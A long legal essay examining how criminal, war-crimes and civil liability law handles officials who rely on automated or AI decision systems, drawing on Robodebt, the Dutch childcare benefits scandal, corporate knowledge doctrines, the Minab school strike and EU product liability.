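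Campbell and Morrison had both seen the February brief about the need for a new law, and neither asked why that need had disappeared a month later. Campbell ran a department of about 34,000 people and was dealing with 58 budget proposals. She said she had concentrated on costs and left the law to the policy department. Morrison's portfolio included 51 proposals, and he said he had relied on the departments' final advice. Holmes wrote of him, "He chose not to inquire." That comes close to an accusation of wilful blindness, but the doctrine requires a suspicion, and Kilgour accepted that Morrison had none. She thought that if he had asked, officials would probably have told him that they now understood better how the plan complied with the law.

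Kilgour's reasons for clearing the two most senior people are plausible, but they would also clear almost anyone at the top of a large organisation. The more proposals a minister has to read, the easier it is to believe that he missed a contradiction in one of them. She also argued that neither would have risked a deception that was likely to be exposed soon. But the scheme ran for more than four years, and the most important documents became public only after a change of government.

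She did not refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors. Some of the best evidence of what they knew was what they told her inquiry, and the law does not allow prosecutors to use it against them. She thought a jury would have a reasonable doubt without that evidence. Golightly, whom several witnesses described as the driving force behind the scheme, had died, so nobody could ask her what she had promised Wilson.

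Kilgour cleared Campbell and Musolino three months before Beach approved the misfeasance settlement, although both officials had held posts covered by that claim. The two outcomes are compatible because Beach was assessing a risk of losing, and reckless indifference is enough for misfeasance. Kilgour was looking for dishonesty and stressed that even serious maladministration is not necessarily corruption. The Point (2026) reported that her findings led to calls to reform the commission and protect whistleblowers.

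### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

In the Netherlands, the tax office paid parents an allowance towards the cost of childcare. From 2013 it used a model that learned from past cases to score applications by the risk that they were wrong. Staff checked the highest-scoring ones by hand, without being told why they had scored highly. One indicator was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. In 2020 the Dutch data protection authority found this use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory.

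The model helped to decide whom the office investigated, but much of the harm came from how officials then treated parents. If a parent had failed to pay a small part of her own contribution, or could not document it, officials often demanded the whole year's allowance back. A parent who had received €12,000 and could not account for €200 might have to repay all of it. Officials also denied payment plans to parents they had labelled as fraudsters. Families lost homes and jobs, and child protection authorities placed some of their children in care. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021 and has since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims.

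As in Australia, an insider had warned of the problem. In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the tax office, advised that the office had treated one group of parents wrongly and should compensate them. Managers did not follow her advice, which became public only in 2020.

In 2020 the Dutch finance ministry reported its own tax office to prosecutors for two possible crimes, extortion by officials and discrimination in the course of their work. In January 2021 the prosecutors announced that they would not open a criminal investigation. Under Dutch law, an official commits extortion by demanding money that the official *knows* is not owed, and the prosecutors saw no sign that individual officials had known this. The country's highest administrative court had upheld the all-or-nothing approach until October 2019, so a caseworker could reasonably have believed that the law required it. The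 prosecutors also found no grounds to suspect individual officials of intentional discrimination.

Prosecutors could not charge the tax office instead, because it is part of the Dutch state. The Supreme Court held in 1994, in a case about a fuel leak at the Volkel air base, that the state is immune from prosecution. Some local public bodies can be prosecuted, but not for tasks that only government can perform.

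The parents' lawyers responded by filing a criminal complaint against five current and former ministers. Only the government or the lower house of parliament can order the prosecution of a Dutch minister for a crime in office, and no prosecution followed.

The Dutch officials had a better legal excuse than the Australians, because judges had endorsed their demands for repayment, whereas Australian tribunals had repeatedly rejected income averaging. The case against the Dutch officials was stronger on nationality, because somebody had chosen to include it in the model. But the staff who checked the files did not see what had produced each score, and the designers did not send the demands.

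### Adding minds together

American prosecutors can sometimes get round this problem. A customer of the Bank of New England repeatedly withdrew more than $10,000 in cash by handing a teller several cheques at once, each for less than that amount. Banks had to report cash withdrawals above $10,000, but the bank did not report these. At its trial, the judge told the jury that if one employee knew part of the reporting requirement, a second knew another part and a third knew the rest, the bank knew all of it. A federal appeals court upheld the conviction in 1987, reasoning that companies divide knowledge among their staff and should not escape liability by doing so.

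This doctrine of collective knowledge, applied to Robodebt, would combine the policy department lawyers' advice that averaging was probably unlawful with the payments staff's knowledge that they were averaging. The government would then have known both things, even if no single person did. But some payments officials honestly believed that the method was lawful. The instruction in *Bank of New England* works when employees hold pieces of information that fit together, but it does not settle what an organisation knows when its employees disagree.

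Other American judges have limited the doctrine. In 2010 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. held that the government could not add together what different employees knew to prove that a contractor had knowingly made false claims. It is also doubtful how far the doctrine can establish intent, because two employees who each know half of a rule have not thereby formed a plan to break it. The jury in the bank's case still had to find that the bank had acted wilfully, and the appeals court pointed to evidence that the bank had been flagrantly indifferent to its duties.

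English criminal courts refuse to combine several people's states of mind to make a company guilty. Under the directing-mind rule, a company has the state of mind of the few people who control it. In *Tesco v Nattrass* (1972), a shop charged a customer more for washing powder than its poster advertised, because the manager had not checked the display. The House of Lords held that the manager was too junior for his fault to count as Tesco's. After a ferry capsized at Zeebrugge in 1987 and 193 people died, Lord Justice Bingham rejected adding together the faults of several people to make the ferry company guilty of manslaughter.

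The rule is easier to satisfy in a small company than in a large one. In 2018 a judge held that even the chief executive and finance director of Barclays were not its directing mind for the deal, because they lacked full authority over it. Parliament responded with the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023. An organisation now commits an economic crime, such as fraud, if a senior manager commits it while acting within the scope of his authority. A senior manager is someone with a significant role in running the organisation or a substantial part of it. The Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in 2025, extends this liability to every offence.

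This rule reaches further down the hierarchy but still requires one person who committed the whole offence. Under a similar rule, Withnell's deception could probably have counted as his organisation's, but Halbert's honest statement could not have counted as a deception, even if another official's knowledge made it false. Australia's federal criminal code lets prosecutors add together the conduct of several employees to show that a company was negligent, but it has no matching provision for knowledge.

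| Rule | Whose state of mind counts | Does it reach public bodies? |
|---|---|---|
| Vicarious liability for misfeasance | One official who had all of it | Yes, in claims for damages |
| Collective knowledge (US) | Several employees combined | Seldom. Nobody can prosecute the federal government, though some criminal statutes cover cities |
| Directing mind (England) | Someone who controls the organisation | Incorporated bodies such as councils, but not government departments, unless a statute removes the Crown's immunity |
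| Senior manager (UK, 2023) | One manager who committed the offence | Subject to the same limit |

Parliament has occasionally removed the Crown's immunity, as it did for corporate manslaughter, which depends on a gross failure by senior management and not on any one person's guilty mind. In the United States, claimants can sue a city for violating the Constitution if its policy or custom caused the harm, but they cannot sue a state under the same statute. In suits against cities, lower courts generally ask whether the problem was obvious enough to put the city on notice, rather than looking for the city's state of mind. In *Farmer v. Brennan*, the prison case, the Supreme Court foresaw "considerable conceptual difficulty" in any search for a government body's subjective thoughts.

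Combining what different officials knew would be less useful in a case about a learned model than in Robodebt, because some of the relevant knowledge may lie outside the agency. In Robodebt, an Australian court could have found all of it in two departments' emails. But if a vendor knows that its model mostly flags honest people and never tells the agency, the agency's staff do not know that the flags are wrong, even collectively. The claimant would then have to show that the vendor was acting as the agency's agent, so that the law treats what it knew as the agency's knowledge, or rely on a rule that does not require knowledge.

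## Military targeting: the mental element of war crimes

Military commanders also depend on what other people know. An analyst may identify a building from satellite photographs, a database stores the result, software proposes the building as a target, and an officer approves the strike. If the building turns out to be a school, whether the officer committed a war crime depends on his state of mind, and international courts disagree about which states of mind are enough.

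### What the Rome Statute requires

The Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court (ICC), lists "intentionally directing attacks" against civilians as a war crime, and has a matching crime for attacks on civilian buildings. The prosecutor does not have to prove that anyone died, because the crime is directing the attack.

Article 30 of the Rome Statute sets the mental element for all crimes in the treaty, unless a more specific rule applies. The accused must have acted with "intent and knowledge". He intends his conduct if he means to engage in it, and he intends a consequence if he means to cause it or is aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". He knows a circumstance if he is aware that it exists.

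Suppose an officer orders a missile strike on a school that he believes is a barracks. He means to hit the building but does not know it is a school, so he does not mean to attack civilians. Article 32 of the Rome Statute excuses him even if his mistake was unreasonable, as English law excuses a man who damages a shed he wrongly believes is his own.

If the officer thought the building might be a school and fired anyway, he was reckless. Most writers think Article 30 does not cover ordinary recklessness, because being aware that something *may* happen is different from being aware that it *will*. *Modes of Liability for AI-Enabled Crimes in International Criminal Law* (Coco, 2026), an article in the US Naval War College's law journal, explains that ICC judges have generally required a high degree of certainty. For example, they convict people who carried out a common plan only if the plan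 was "virtually certain" to result in a crime, which is close to the English test for oblique intention.

### "Wilfully" at the Yugoslavia tribunal

In 1993 the UN Security Council set up a tribunal to try crimes from the wars in the former Yugoslavia. Its judges drew on the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty that makes it a war crime to "wilfully" make civilians the object of attack. The International Committee of the Red Cross's commentary on the treaty interprets "wilfully" to include recklessness but not ordinary negligence. It describes a reckless person as someone who is uncertain of a result but "accepts the possibility of it happening".

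The tribunal followed this reading when it convicted Stanislav Galić, a Bosnian Serb general whose troops shelled and sniped at civilians in besieged Sarajevo. The trial judges wrote in 2003 that an attacker who doubts whether a person is a civilian must treat him as one. In such a case, the prosecutor has to show that a reasonable person could not have believed the victim was a combatant. Although the judges had just excluded negligence, they also thought it enough that the attacker "should have been aware" that the victim was a civilian, which sounds like a negligence standard.

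It is unclear whether this broader test binds countries that never joined the protocol, such as the United States. Supporters say it has become customary law, which is unwritten and binds all states. *Recklessness Intent and War Crimes* (2021) points out that supporters typically rely on the decisions of international tribunals, although states have the main responsibility for trying war crimes.

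### Civilians near a real target

If the building really is an arms depot, harming civilians nearby is not necessarily a crime. The Rome Statute punishes a commander who launches an attack knowing it will cause civilian harm "clearly excessive" in relation to the military advantage he expects.

Judges assess a commander's decision on the information the commander had at the time. Lawyers often call this the Rendulic rule, after Lothar Rendulic, a German general who devastated the Norwegian province of Finnmark in 1944 because he expected Soviet troops to pursue him, which they did not. In 1948 an American military tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted him on that charge because he had judged honestly on the facts as they appeared to him. The judges in *Galić* used a stricter version, asking what a reasonably well-informed person would have expected after making reasonable use of the available information.

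Suppose Julia, a colonel, plans to strike a depot in a town. A model predicts that five civilians will die, which she thinks acceptable, but the strike kills sixty. Under the Rome Statute, she is not guilty if she believed the prediction. If she had read that the model usually misses half the people in crowded districts, she would have expected about ten deaths, and the court would have to decide whether she knew that ten was clearly excessive. Under the *Galić* test, the court could also consider this error rate if she had never read about it but could easily have looked it up.

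A further problem arises if the software weighs the deaths against the military advantage. According to the ICC's Elements of Crimes, the accused must personally have made the value judgement that the harm was excessive. If Julia's screen displays only the word "proportionate", she may never have made the comparison herself. Even if a court treated her approval as adopting the software's finding, she would have adopted a finding that the harm was acceptable, not that it was excessive.

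### A target list that is sometimes wrong

Suppose Julia's next target is a building that a system has labelled a barracks. She knows what share of the system's proposed targets turn out to be civilian, which is the relevant figure, as it was for the benefit flags.

If that share is 1%, almost any court would acquit Julia of attacking civilians. If it is 50%, she is aware only that the building *may* be civilian, so Article 30 would probably protect her. She would be liable under that article only if the share were close to 100%, and hardly anyone would choose targets with a system that was nearly always wrong. Read literally, the Red Cross commentary would make her liable even at 1%, because she accepts the possibility of a mistake. Courts are unlikely to go that far, since human analysts also make mistakes. The reasonable-person test from *Galić* is more workable. A reasonable person could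 believe the building was a barracks at 1%, but hardly at 50% without other evidence.

The number of strikes complicates this. The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* reports that the US military used Maven, a targeting platform built by Palantir, to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. If 1% of 1,000 proposed targets were civilian, a commander who approved the whole list could expect to hit ten civilian buildings, and the chance of hitting none would be about 1 in 23,000. Like the manager who stopped every flagged claimant's payments, she would be virtually certain that some of her decisions were mistakes. But she would direct each attack at what she believed was a military target. A court that added the strikes together would treat most commanders in any large war as criminals, including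 those who relied only on human analysts.

A hurried approval helps Julia under Article 30, because she learns less about the building. If she kept the review short to avoid finding out more, she was wilfully blind, but a prosecutor could not count on that doctrine because the Rome Statute does not mention it. Under a test of recklessness, unnecessary haste counts against her, because she saw a risk and had no good reason to take it. She may have only twenty seconds to review a missile launcher that is about to fire, but she could wait until the next day to approve a strike on a barracks.

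A warning about the particular building matters more than a general memo that the system often misses buildings whose use has changed. If Julia believes a note saying that the barracks is now a school and approves the strike anyway, she is guilty under both Article 30 and the Yugoslavia tribunal's test. If she reads the note but sincerely trusts the system more, she is not guilty under Article 30 but probably is under the tribunal's test.

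In each row of this table, the target turns out to be civilian.

| What Julia knew and did | Article 30 | Yugoslavia tribunal's "wilfully" |
|---|---|---|
| 1% error rate, full review, no warning | Not guilty | Not guilty |
| 10% error rate, 20 seconds to stop a suspected launcher | Not guilty | Probably not guilty |
| 10% error rate, 20 seconds spent on a fixed building | Not guilty | Arguable |
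| The same, after reading the general memo | Not guilty | Probably guilty |
| 50% error rate, no other evidence, no check | Probably not guilty | Guilty |
| Any error rate, and she believes the note about the school | Guilty | Guilty |

Julia could also misjudge what an error rate means. A 1% error rate measured in open desert is a poor guide to how often the system will err in a crowded town. Coco mentions a system trained in one environment and deployed in another where it predictably fails, which some writers think could satisfy Article 30. But Julia would have to be aware of the problem, and it is disputed how much technical understanding the law should expect of her. Coco cites *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Bo, Bruun and Boulanin, 2022) for the view that courts should consider what she knew about the system's likely effects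 in the particular operation. That seems fairer than expecting a colonel to understand how a neural network works.

### Answering for subordinates

Article 28 of the Rome Statute makes superiors liable for crimes by people under their effective control if they failed to take reasonable measures to prevent or punish them. A military commander is liable if he knew of the crimes or, in the circumstances, "should have known", so carelessness can be enough to convict him. A civilian superior, such as a defence minister, is liable only if he knew of the crimes or "consciously disregarded information which clearly indicated" them, which requires more than carelessness.

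Suppose Keith, a captain under Julia's command, approves strikes on buildings that he knows are civilian. Six reports about the strikes reach both Julia and Laura, the defence minister, but neither reads them. Julia should have known, so she is liable if she could have stopped him. Laura is probably not liable, because she can hardly have consciously disregarded reports she never read. If she had read them and done nothing, she would be liable too, provided that Keith was under her effective control.

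Now suppose that Keith believed every label the system gave him. Under Article 30 he has committed no crime, so Julia has no crime to answer for, however badly she supervised him. The "should have known" standard does not change this, because it lowers the test only for a commander's knowledge of someone else's crime.

A court could not solve this by treating the system as Julia's subordinate. Command responsibility generally requires that a subordinate commit a crime, and Coco objects that a weapon is not a person and cannot form criminal intent. Accepting recklessness for the underlying crime would, however, widen command responsibility, because Keith might then be guilty because he ignored the memo, and Julia could be liable for failing to stop him.

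### The school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A UN fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, 123 of them children (Shalev, 2026, *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran*). The local prosecutor counted 156, including 120 schoolchildren, while Iranian state media reported 182 deaths, according to Egypt Independent.

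The missile was a Tomahawk, which only the United States fired in that war. The Pentagon investigators' findings reached US Central Command in April, an official told Egypt Independent. On 19 May the head of Central Command conceded that the inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile. In July the Associated Press (2026) reported that the administration had still not directly accepted blame. In October, Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that the Pentagon would withhold the findings until after the 3 November elections. They were still unpublished on 26 November, according to O'Connor's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026).

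Most public information about the cause comes from officials who spoke to reporters. They have said that the military relied on outdated intelligence and mistook the site for a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that an analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier, but colleagues missed the analyst's note and the computer systems involved were not connected. According to Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance. Reviewers who did not compare new images with old ones would have had little reason to doubt the target.

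The role of AI remains disputed. Just Security reported that officials early in the investigation thought it unlikely that an AI-assisted system had caused the error, and Semafor's sources blamed people. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites senior US officials as saying that the Pentagon used Maven to identify priority targets in the campaign as a whole. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) relays a Bloomberg report that Maven recommended the school site itself. The retired general David Petraeus told a conference in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. According to IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026), the Pentagon's unreleased review reportedly blames reliance on Maven, outdated intelligence and cuts to the staff who work on civilian harm.

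Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (Outlook India, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, September 2026). Maven reportedly ran Claude, a model made by Anthropic. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* concluded from the findings then available that a chatbot like Claude had apparently played no decisive role in choosing targets. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used*, June 2026).

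Most of these accounts can be true together. Maven may have recommended the site because a database still listed it as military, and a person may then have approved it. The approving officer's guilt depends less on whether the mistake began with software than on whether he knew how old the information was.

The UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, explains that the mission thought the Americans had aimed at the school building rather than hitting it by accident while attacking the nearby base. The mission called the failure to identify the school "beyond mere negligence" and concluded that the United States had "acted wilfully", by which it meant recklessly, so it used the broader test. The evidence reported so far would probably not be enough under Article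 30, because nobody has reported that the person who approved the strike knew the building was a school.

The rule about excessive harm does not fit either. It covers civilian deaths that a commander weighs against the value of a nearby target, but according to the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran*, initial investigations suggest that the school itself was the direct object of a precision strike.

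*The Iran IIFFM's Unconvincing War Crimes Analysis* (Opinio Juris, 2026) rejects the mission's war-crimes analysis, and Rona, in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran* (2026), thinks the mission could have said more to make a convincing case. One difficulty is that the mission attributed recklessness to a country. The analyst knew that the site had changed but may not have known that anyone planned to strike it. The reviewers may have known that some of their data was old but known nothing about this building. As with Robodebt, perhaps no one person had all the relevant knowledge.

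A state can be responsible for breaking the law of war without proof that any individual had a guilty mind, but a criminal trial needs an individual defendant. Neither the United States nor Iran has joined the ICC, so a trial there is unlikely. An American court martial could convict an officer of dereliction of duty for negligence alone, though dereliction is a much less serious offence than a war crime.

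A case against senior officials would be harder still. A Lawfare article urged investigators to consider whether Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's cuts to the offices working to reduce civilian harm had played a part. Even if they had, that would not be enough to convict a civilian superior under Article 28, because he must have had information that clearly pointed to crimes by his subordinates.

Trumbull (2026), in *The Limits of the Law of Armed Conflict*, argues that the law of war cannot provide the clarity the public wants immediately after an attack that kills civilians. One reason is that the law judges officers on the information available to them at the time, so a judge would need to see what was on the approving officer's screen. The Pentagon has not published it.

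### Is there a responsibility gap?

Many writers argue that AI will leave nobody to punish for unlawful attacks. In *Autonomous cyber capabilities and individual criminal responsibility for war crimes*, Jain (2021) describes this "responsibility gap" as arising when an algorithm, or a human relying on one, carries out the act and no human has the mens rea for the crime.

Marta Bo, a researcher at the Asser Institute in The Hague, has argued that the Rome Statute's crime of attacking civilians should be read to include some forms of conscious risk-taking, such as a commander knowingly accepting the risk of killing civilians. But the Asser Institute's *New publication*, which summarises her article, notes that even this lower standard would not be met in most cases where humans and machines work together. Automation changes what the people involved notice, so they may never become aware of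 a specific risk, which was also the defence of the jail officer who trusted a risk score.

A second Asser Institute summary describes another proposal, under which a court might hold people liable by omission for failing to stop an attack once it is under way. According to Opinio Juris' *Three Individual Criminal Responsibility Gaps with Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022), a difficulty is that this kind of liability seems to cover only crimes defined by a result, whereas the Rome Statute's crimes of unlawful attack are defined by conduct.

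Other scholars think that existing law already covers the people who should be held responsible. Some argue, as Coco reports, that an autonomous system does not break the chain of responsibility, because humans decide how it works. Coco agrees about deliberate crimes. In one of his examples, a specialist secretly corrupts an enemy's targeting data so that its weapons strike hospitals and shelters. The specialist is an ordinary perpetrator, much as if he had pulled the trigger.

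Coco's harder example is a general who knows that a weapon has mistaken civilians for fighters, dismisses the concerns and lets it operate alone, after which it destroys a school. Coco thinks it more accurate to call the general a direct perpetrator, since the weapon is only a tool, though some would say he acted through an innocent agent. Either way, he could be guilty if recklessness is enough, but probably not if Article 30 applies. The doctrines for linking a person to a crime work reasonably well here, and the dispute is mostly about the mental element. Coco concludes that lawmakers should consider lowering that requirement where necessary. He also discusses turning command responsibility into a separate offence of failing to take proper measures, which might remove the need to prove a subordinate's crime.

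The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller has defended autonomous weapons against critics who, in his view, compare them with an idealised human soldier. Real soldiers also make terrible mistakes, which the law often leaves unpunished. In October 2015 an American gunship destroyed a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The military disciplined 16 service members but brought no criminal charges, because its investigators found that none of them knew they were attacking a hospital.

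*Countering the Humans vs AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (Bo, 2025) answers Heller by disputing that accountability gaps are inevitable, whether or not AI causes the mistake. Kunduz supports Heller's point that the problem is older than AI, but that doesn't mean the law should leave it alone, especially if software lets commanders approve many more strikes in a day.

AI systems could also make recklessness easier to prove if armies measured how often the systems' targets were wrong. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is whether "anyone checks the answer afterwards". A commander who had read the results of such checks could not easily claim that she saw no risk. Under Article 30, however, that knowledge might not be enough to convict her unless the results made it virtually certain that she was attacking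 civilians.

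## Strict liability: paying for harm without proving a state of mind

A prosecutor can lose a war crimes case because he cannot prove what the officer knew, even when everyone agrees that the building was a school. Lawmakers can remove that obstacle with strict liability, which makes a person liable regardless of what she knew or intended, or how careful she was. Explosives are the classic example. As Weil explains in *Your AI Breaks It?*, a person hit by rubble from a nearby blast can claim compensation even if the people who set it off took reasonable precautions.

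The injured person must still prove that he suffered harm and that the blast caused it. Causation can be difficult to prove in official decisions. Suppose a model flags a claimant on the day he misses a compulsory interview, and the law requires the office to stop his payments for missing it, regardless of the flag. The flag probably did not cause his loss, so strict liability for bad flags would not help him.

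Three different rules go by the same name, and arguments against one of them often do not apply to the others.

| Rule | Who is liable | What the other side must still prove | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict criminal liability | An individual | The offence happened, and the law makes her answerable for it | A conviction, usually with a fine |
| Strict product liability | The maker of the software | A defect, harm of a listed kind, and causation | The maker pays compensation |
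| No-fault state liability | The government | Harm, caused by an official act that the rule covers | The public pays compensation |

### Convicting the person in charge

John Park was president of Acme Markets, an American supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees. In 1970 the Food and Drug Administration told him that one of Acme's warehouses was insanitary, and the next year inspectors found signs of rodents in another, in Baltimore. Park said he had left the problem to subordinates he trusted. The inspectors returned in 1972 and still found rodents. A jury convicted him, and the judge fined him $250.

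The Supreme Court upheld Park's conviction in *United States v. Park* (1975). Under the responsible corporate officer doctrine, prosecutors had to show only that Park's position gave him the authority to prevent or correct the violation and that he had failed to do so. He could have defended himself by showing that he was "powerless" to prevent it.

The punishment can include prison. In 2016 a federal appeals court upheld three-month sentences for two egg producers whose eggs had spread salmonella, although they had not admitted knowing that the eggs were contaminated. One of the two judges in the majority thought the doctrine required at least negligence, so it is disputed whether this liability is strict.

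A department head would not escape liability just by working for the government. In 1990 another appeals court upheld the convictions of three civilian managers at a US Army chemical weapons site for knowingly mishandling hazardous waste, and held that the government's immunity did not protect them. But Congress would have to create a suitable offence, because the doctrine has developed around statutes on matters such as food, drugs and pollution.

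Suppose Congress made it an offence for an agency to demand money that a person does not owe, and made the agency's head liable. She would be in much the same position as Park. She chose the job, she has more power than anyone else at the agency to switch off the AI system, and she could not defend herself by saying that she had left the legal questions to others. Prosecutors would not need to prove that she knew the demands were wrong.

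The head of a benefits agency has less control than Park did. Park could have closed the warehouse until the rodents were gone, but she cannot close the agency until it stops making mistakes. If Australia's disability insurance scheme got one in 10,000 of its 660,000 daily claims wrong, and each mistake were an offence, its chief executive would commit 66 offences a day, however good her software was. Legislators also set her budget, so she may be unable to pay for better checks. I think it would be fair to hold her strictly liable only for something she could prevent entirely, such as putting an untested tool into use, and to punish her only with a fine.

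In *Punishing Artificial Intelligence*, Abbott and Sarch (2019) consider cases in which a machine does something that would be a crime if a person did it, but nobody behind the machine has a guilty mind. They argue against punishing the machine and suggest that the law designate a "Responsible Person" to answer for it. This would normally be the manufacturer or supplier for a commercial product, and for other systems the owner or, failing that, the developer or user. Abbott and Sarch would make it a crime for the Responsible Person to negligently or recklessly breach new duties of supervision.

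They have "serious reservations" about going further and convicting people who were not at fault. Such crimes could be justified only as a last resort, for unusually dangerous activities, and using AI is not obviously one of them. In some fields it may soon be unreasonable not to use it. They also want any company's Responsible Person to be an executive, so that the company cannot appoint a junior employee as the "fall guy". An agency would be similarly tempted to blame a caseworker like Carol, who stopped payments because a flag appeared.

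Their default rule has an awkward result for government. If an agency bought its tool, the supplier would be responsible, not the officials who chose and used it. If the agency built the tool, the agency would be responsible as its owner, but nobody can prosecute the US federal government.

### Drivers who are not driving

Legislators have thought hardest about how to treat blameless people who rely on machines when writing rules for automated vehicles, and they have mostly moved away from punishing the person at the controls.

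A French ordinance of 2021 exempts the driver from criminal liability for driving offences while an automated system controls the car, provided that she uses it properly and is ready to take over when prompted. If the car injures someone while the system is in control, the manufacturer can be guilty, but only if the manufacturer was at fault. In 2022 the Law Commission and its Scottish counterpart recommended a similar immunity for a "user-in-charge", and Parliament enacted one in the Automated Vehicles Act 2024. The car must give the user a clear warning and enough time to understand the situation. If she fails to respond, she becomes legally responsible as a driver again.

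The amount of time is crucial because people are bad at supervising a machine that rarely fails. A driver who must take over in half a second will crash no matter how careful she is, so punishing her for the crash is strict liability in practice, even if the statute mentions negligence. The same is true of Fiona, the caseworker who has two minutes and 15 seconds to review a 40-page file. A law that punished her for every mistake she approved would punish her for her workload.

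British law deals with compensation separately. Since 2021, when an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer has had to pay the victim without proof that anyone was careless. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer, but the victim does not have to wait for that dispute to be settled.

### What the maker of the software owes

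After a burglary, police run a blurred still from a security camera through face-search software that they rent online. The top match is Marcus, a warehouse worker, and a witness picks him out of a line-up. The detective makes the usual checks and tells a judge exactly how she found him, and the judge orders his detention. Nobody has lied or been careless, but Marcus spends 30 days in jail and loses €3,000 in wages before a video shows that he was at work.

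In the European Union, someone harmed by an official's reliance on a model might look first to the company that made the software. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) makes manufacturers liable without fault and expressly counts software as a product, including software used over the internet. The developer of an AI system counts as its manufacturer. According to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, the rules apply to products that reach the market or come into use after 9 December 2026. A 1985 directive still covers older products.

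Marcus would have to prove that the software was defective, meaning less safe than the public is entitled to expect or the law requires. The directive makes this easier to prove in several ways.

If Marcus presents enough evidence to make his claim plausible, the court can order the company to disclose its evidence, such as its accuracy tests on blurred images. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. It also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, or lacked the means to keep logs that the law requires. If the case is so technical that proof would be excessively difficult, Marcus has to show only that a defect was *likely*, without explaining how the AI works. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

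A notice that a match is only a lead would not necessarily protect the company. Under the directive, warnings do not make an otherwise defective product safe, and the court must consider how people will foreseeably use it, including mistakes caused by a lack of concentration. Busy officers' tendency to trust the first name on a list is arguably such a mistake. A third party's contribution to the harm does not reduce the maker's liability either, so the company could not pay less by blaming the detective. It would have a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect using the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time.

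Even so, Marcus would probably get nothing for his month in jail. The directive covers death, personal injury, damage to property and the loss of personal data. It does not list loss of liberty, and his lost wages resulted from his detention, not from an injury. If he developed a medically recognised psychological illness, he could claim for the illness and the losses it caused.

A person whom a model wrongly marks as a fraudster is worse off still, because losing a benefit is pure economic loss. Under the directive, pure economic loss, discrimination and breaches of privacy should not by themselves trigger liability. These are the harms a benefits model is most likely to cause.

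It is also unclear whether an agency that builds its own model is a manufacturer. The definition includes anyone who develops a product for their own use, but the product must come into use "in the course of a commercial activity". Under the directive's preamble, this can include products made for a publicly funded service, which might cover a public hospital's diagnostic software. A fraud model is a harder case, because a tax or benefits office using one is exercising state power and not selling anything.

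Each member state has to put the directive into its own law. The German parliament first debated a bill on 4 March 2026, and the new rules are due to start on 9 December, according to A&O Shearman's *Germany* (2026). DIHK, which represents German chambers of industry and commerce, objected that the bill's rules on proof went further than the directive required and would create disproportionate paperwork for companies.

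### The AI directive that the Commission withdrew

The Commission had also proposed an AI Liability Directive in September 2022. It would have left claimants to prove fault, though people often describe it as strict liability. According to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*, it would have let courts presume a causal link in claims over damage from AI, unless the defendant showed otherwise, and order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems. Parliament had gone further in 2020, calling for strict liability for the operators of high-risk AI systems, a rule that might have covered some public bodies that use them.

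The Commission announced in February 2025 that it planned to withdraw the proposal, and formally did so that October. It cited "no foreseeable agreement" on it, as ITPro's *The EU just shelved its AI liability directive* reports. The withdrawal was also part of a drive to simplify EU law and make Europe more competitive. The announcement came just after the US vice-president, JD Vance, criticised European AI regulation at a summit in Paris. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) says that American pressure may have played a part but that the proposal was already in trouble. One parliamentary committee later called the proposal premature and unnecessary.

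The argument has started again, and *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) connects this with recent incidents involving AI agents. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a debate that October in which Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament asked for a new law, while a leading centre-right member said the AI Act already gave the EU a full rulebook. The Green member Kim van Sparrentak said, "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative". The new product rules already cover exploding chargers, but a new law would help the person who lost a benefit only if it covered financial loss or made the agency itself liable.

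### When the state pays

France is known for making the state pay without fault. In 1945 police in Paris fired at a car that had failed to stop, and a bullet killed a man sitting outside his bar. In *Lecomte* (1949), France's highest administrative court held the state liable even though the officer had not been at fault, because police guns expose bystanders to an exceptional risk. But this rule protects bystanders. Marcus was the person the police were after, and people in his position generally have to prove fault.

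A separate French statute would help Marcus. It gives anyone whom the courts detain before trial and later clear a right to full compensation for financial loss and distress, with a few exceptions. He would not have to show that anybody made a mistake. The statute does not cover ordinary police custody, so if the police had released him after a day, he would have had to prove gross fault in the justice system.

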